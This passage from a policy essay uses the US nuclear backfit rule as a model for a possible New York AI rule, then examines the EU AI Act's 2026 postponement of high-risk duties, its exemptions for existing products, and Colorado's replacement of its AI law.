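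### The nuclear backfit rule

American nuclear regulators have to weigh the costs before they change the rules for an existing plant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* section defines a backfit as a change to a plant, or to the procedures for running it, that results from a new rule or a new official interpretation. As the text stood in July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may require a backfit only if it would substantially increase public protection and that increase justifies the cost to the plant. The analysis covers factors such as lost operating time, workers' exposure to radiation, and whether added complexity would make the plant less safe.

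The NRC can skip this test in three situations:

- The plant does not comply with its licence, an existing rule or its owner's written commitments.
- The change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public.
- The NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate.

The NRC must document its reasons for using an exception to its backfitting rule, but in an emergency it can act first and write them down afterwards. For newer plants, the rule's protection begins with the construction permit, so it covers a half-built reactor. The NRC's guidelines call backfitting an inherent part of regulation, and later guidance says formal review "ensures discipline, predictability" and a good use of resources.

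The NRC had ordered many changes after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and plant owners complained that its staff imposed them without weighing the costs. The agency tightened its backfit rule in 1985. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because its wording might have let the agency consider cost when deciding what counted as adequate protection. The NRC added the exceptions in 1988, and the court upheld the new version the following year.

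Some improvements do pass the test. In 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to withstand a complete loss of AC power. It estimated that this would cost the industry about $60 million and avoid 145,000 person-rem, a measure of the total radiation dose to a population. The NRC then valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000, which put the benefit at $145 million. It now uses $5,200, so more safety measures can pass the same test.

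Rare disasters are harder to fit into such a calculation. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC used the adequate-protection exception to order extra emergency equipment. Its staff also wanted about 30 reactors to install filters that would trap radioactive material if operators had to vent gas from a damaged reactor. Several European countries require these filters. The measured benefits fell short of the costs, largely because such accidents are unlikely, but the staff recommended the filters for reasons that were hard to quantify. The commissioners declined to order them in 2013 and abandoned the idea in 2015. In 2019 the commission voted 3 to 2 to drop a proposed requirement that plants protect emergency equipment against newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards.

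Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists say the rule protects old plants by making the regulator prove that a safety measure is worth its price. The criticism has some force, because nearly all American reactors received their construction permits before 1980 and the rule sets no date by which they must meet current standards. The exception for adequate protection partly addresses this, but the NRC has never defined that term with a number, so how the exception is applied depends a good deal on who the commissioners are.

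Plant owners have the opposite complaint, that NRC staff can use the compliance exception to avoid the cost test. In 2015 the staff told Exelon that valves at its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois did not comply with the rules, although the agency had accepted the company's analysis years earlier. Exelon appealed and won in 2016. The case shows why the rule matters to firms, since a regulator can change a firm's duties by reinterpreting an existing requirement.

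### What an AI version would require

New York could write a rule like the NRC's for its new AI office. The office could then impose costly changes on an existing model only after showing that the safety gain would be substantial and would justify the expense. The rule wouldn't bind the legislature, just as the NRC's rule doesn't bind Congress.

The office would first need a date on which protection begins. For nuclear plants, a permit can provide that date, but New York doesn't license models, so the office would have to use the release date or a registered start of training. It would also need a description of what it had accepted as of that date. A developer's published framework might serve as that description, though the developer writes it alone and can change it at any time.

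The cost test would be much less reliable than the NRC's. Suppose a monitoring system costs $5 million a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would do $1 billion of harm. If that chance is 2 percent a year, the system prevents $10 million of expected harm and passes. If the chance is 0.2 percent, it prevents $1 million and fails. Nuclear engineers can base such estimates on decades of records on pumps and valves, and even they struggle with rare accidents. Nobody can yet tell a 2 percent risk from a 0.2 percent risk for a frontier model, so whichever side has the burden of proof will usually lose.

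A sensible AI version would therefore be narrower than the NRC's. It could cover changes that require retraining a model or rebuilding secure facilities, where a mistake wastes the most money. Reporting duties need only a lighter check, and the NRC already has a separate rule for requests for information. The office should also be free to act quickly after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, as long as it explains its decision within, say, 60 days. If a full analysis took two years, many of the models it covered would be out of use before it was finished.

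### The EU's late postponement

The EU faced a different transition problem in 2026, because the duties it wanted to change had not yet started. It published the amendment to the AI Act in its official journal on 24 July, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. The amendment postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

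The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have given companies six months to comply for Annex III uses and twelve for products, starting when the Commission decided that enough standards and guidance were available. If no decision came, the duties would have started on the same dates the EU eventually chose. The Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates, mainly for legal certainty.

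Their preference is understandable, because the trigger depended on the Commission's judgment of what was "adequate" and six months is a short time to finish assessing a product. But the negotiators kept the latest dates in the proposal and removed any chance of an earlier start. If the Commission had found everything ready on the day the amendment took effect, the duties for hiring software would have begun in late January 2027. The public therefore lost at most ten months of protection, and probably much less, since the standards were not ready.

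A fixed date also leaves the original problem unsolved if the standards are late again. The preamble to the European Union's amendment says the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place in time to avoid further delays, but the new dates don't depend on that support. The EU declined to enforce the duties without standards in August 2026, so a company has to judge for itself whether the EU would do so in December 2027.

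### Products already on the market

The amendment expanded one of the exemptions for older products in Article 111 of the AI Act. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The cut-off was 2 August 2026, but it now moves with the start of the duties. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling it under the old conditions indefinitely, while a rival that launches in January 2028 must comply from the first day. According to the European Union's preamble, if a single unit was lawfully on the market before the cut-off, the company can sell further units of the same type and model.

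This exemption encourages the early entry that Shavell warned about. It has no general time limit, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For everyone else, it gives companies a reason to leave a design alone. Leaving a design alone may suit a machine, but software usually needs regular changes, and a provider might postpone a useful one for fear that regulators would call it significant.

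General-purpose models from before August 2025 instead have a deadline of 2 August 2027, which the amendment left unchanged. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines add that providers need not retrain older models where that is impossible, or recover information about past training where that would be a disproportionate burden, as long as they explain the gap. This is close to what Shavell's reasoning recommends, because the developer must document and monitor an old model like a new one but doesn't have to repeat the training.

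Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video got a shorter grace period. If their systems were on the market before 2 August 2026, they had until 2 December to mark the output as artificial. Systems launched later had to comply immediately. The new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, in force since 2 December, also apply to older systems, and it is hard to see why investment in producing such material would deserve protection.

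### Firms that prepared on time

The postponement favored companies that had waited to comply. Suppose two companies sell hiring software in the EU. One finished its compliance system in July 2026 and pays €400,000 a year to run it, while the other did nothing. Over the 16-month delay, the first company either pays about €530,000 that its rival does not, or dismantles the system and loses trained staff. If the standards differ from what it assumed, it also pays for changes, while its rival can build to the actual standards from the start.

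Companies that prepared for the August deadline had little choice. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, but the Parliament did not adopt its position until 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the text only on 29 June. Until then the August deadline was still law, and a company that ignored it was betting that the delay would pass in time. Preparing early may still have helped companies win cautious customers, but they had counted on the law to impose the same costs on their rivals.

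Kaplow warned that if a government repeatedly promises one thing and does another, people will eventually expect the second. One postponement is not yet a pattern, but companies will remember it when they plan for December 2027. The EU could have limited the damage by deciding earlier, or by letting companies that had completed an assessment before the delay rely on it for a few years, regardless of the final standards. It did something similar for makers of machinery. The amendment moved most of their AI duties into a separate law. Until that law has its own standards, machines that meet the AI Act's standards will count as compliant, so work on those standards keeps its value.

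### Colorado

Colorado went further than the EU and abandoned most of the duties it had postponed. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI law with reservations in May 2024 and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. The law required developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care against discrimination. Users also had to run a risk management programme and assess the effects of their systems every year.

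In August 2025 the legislature had not agreed on a replacement, so it moved the law's start date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, about six weeks before the original duties would have taken effect, it replaced the law with the narrower one based mainly on notices, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Companies in Colorado had more warning than those in the EU, because the governor had criticised the law on the day he signed it. The first postponement came more than five months before the deadline, which gave firms time to stop spending. But firms that kept spending fared worse than those in the EU. A company that built a compliance system for the EU can expect to need most of it in December 2027, whereas Colorado no longer requires the risk programmes and yearly assessments it had demanded. Companies that prepared for Colorado's law may be able to use some of that work for the AI Act, but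 only if they also sell hiring software in Europe.
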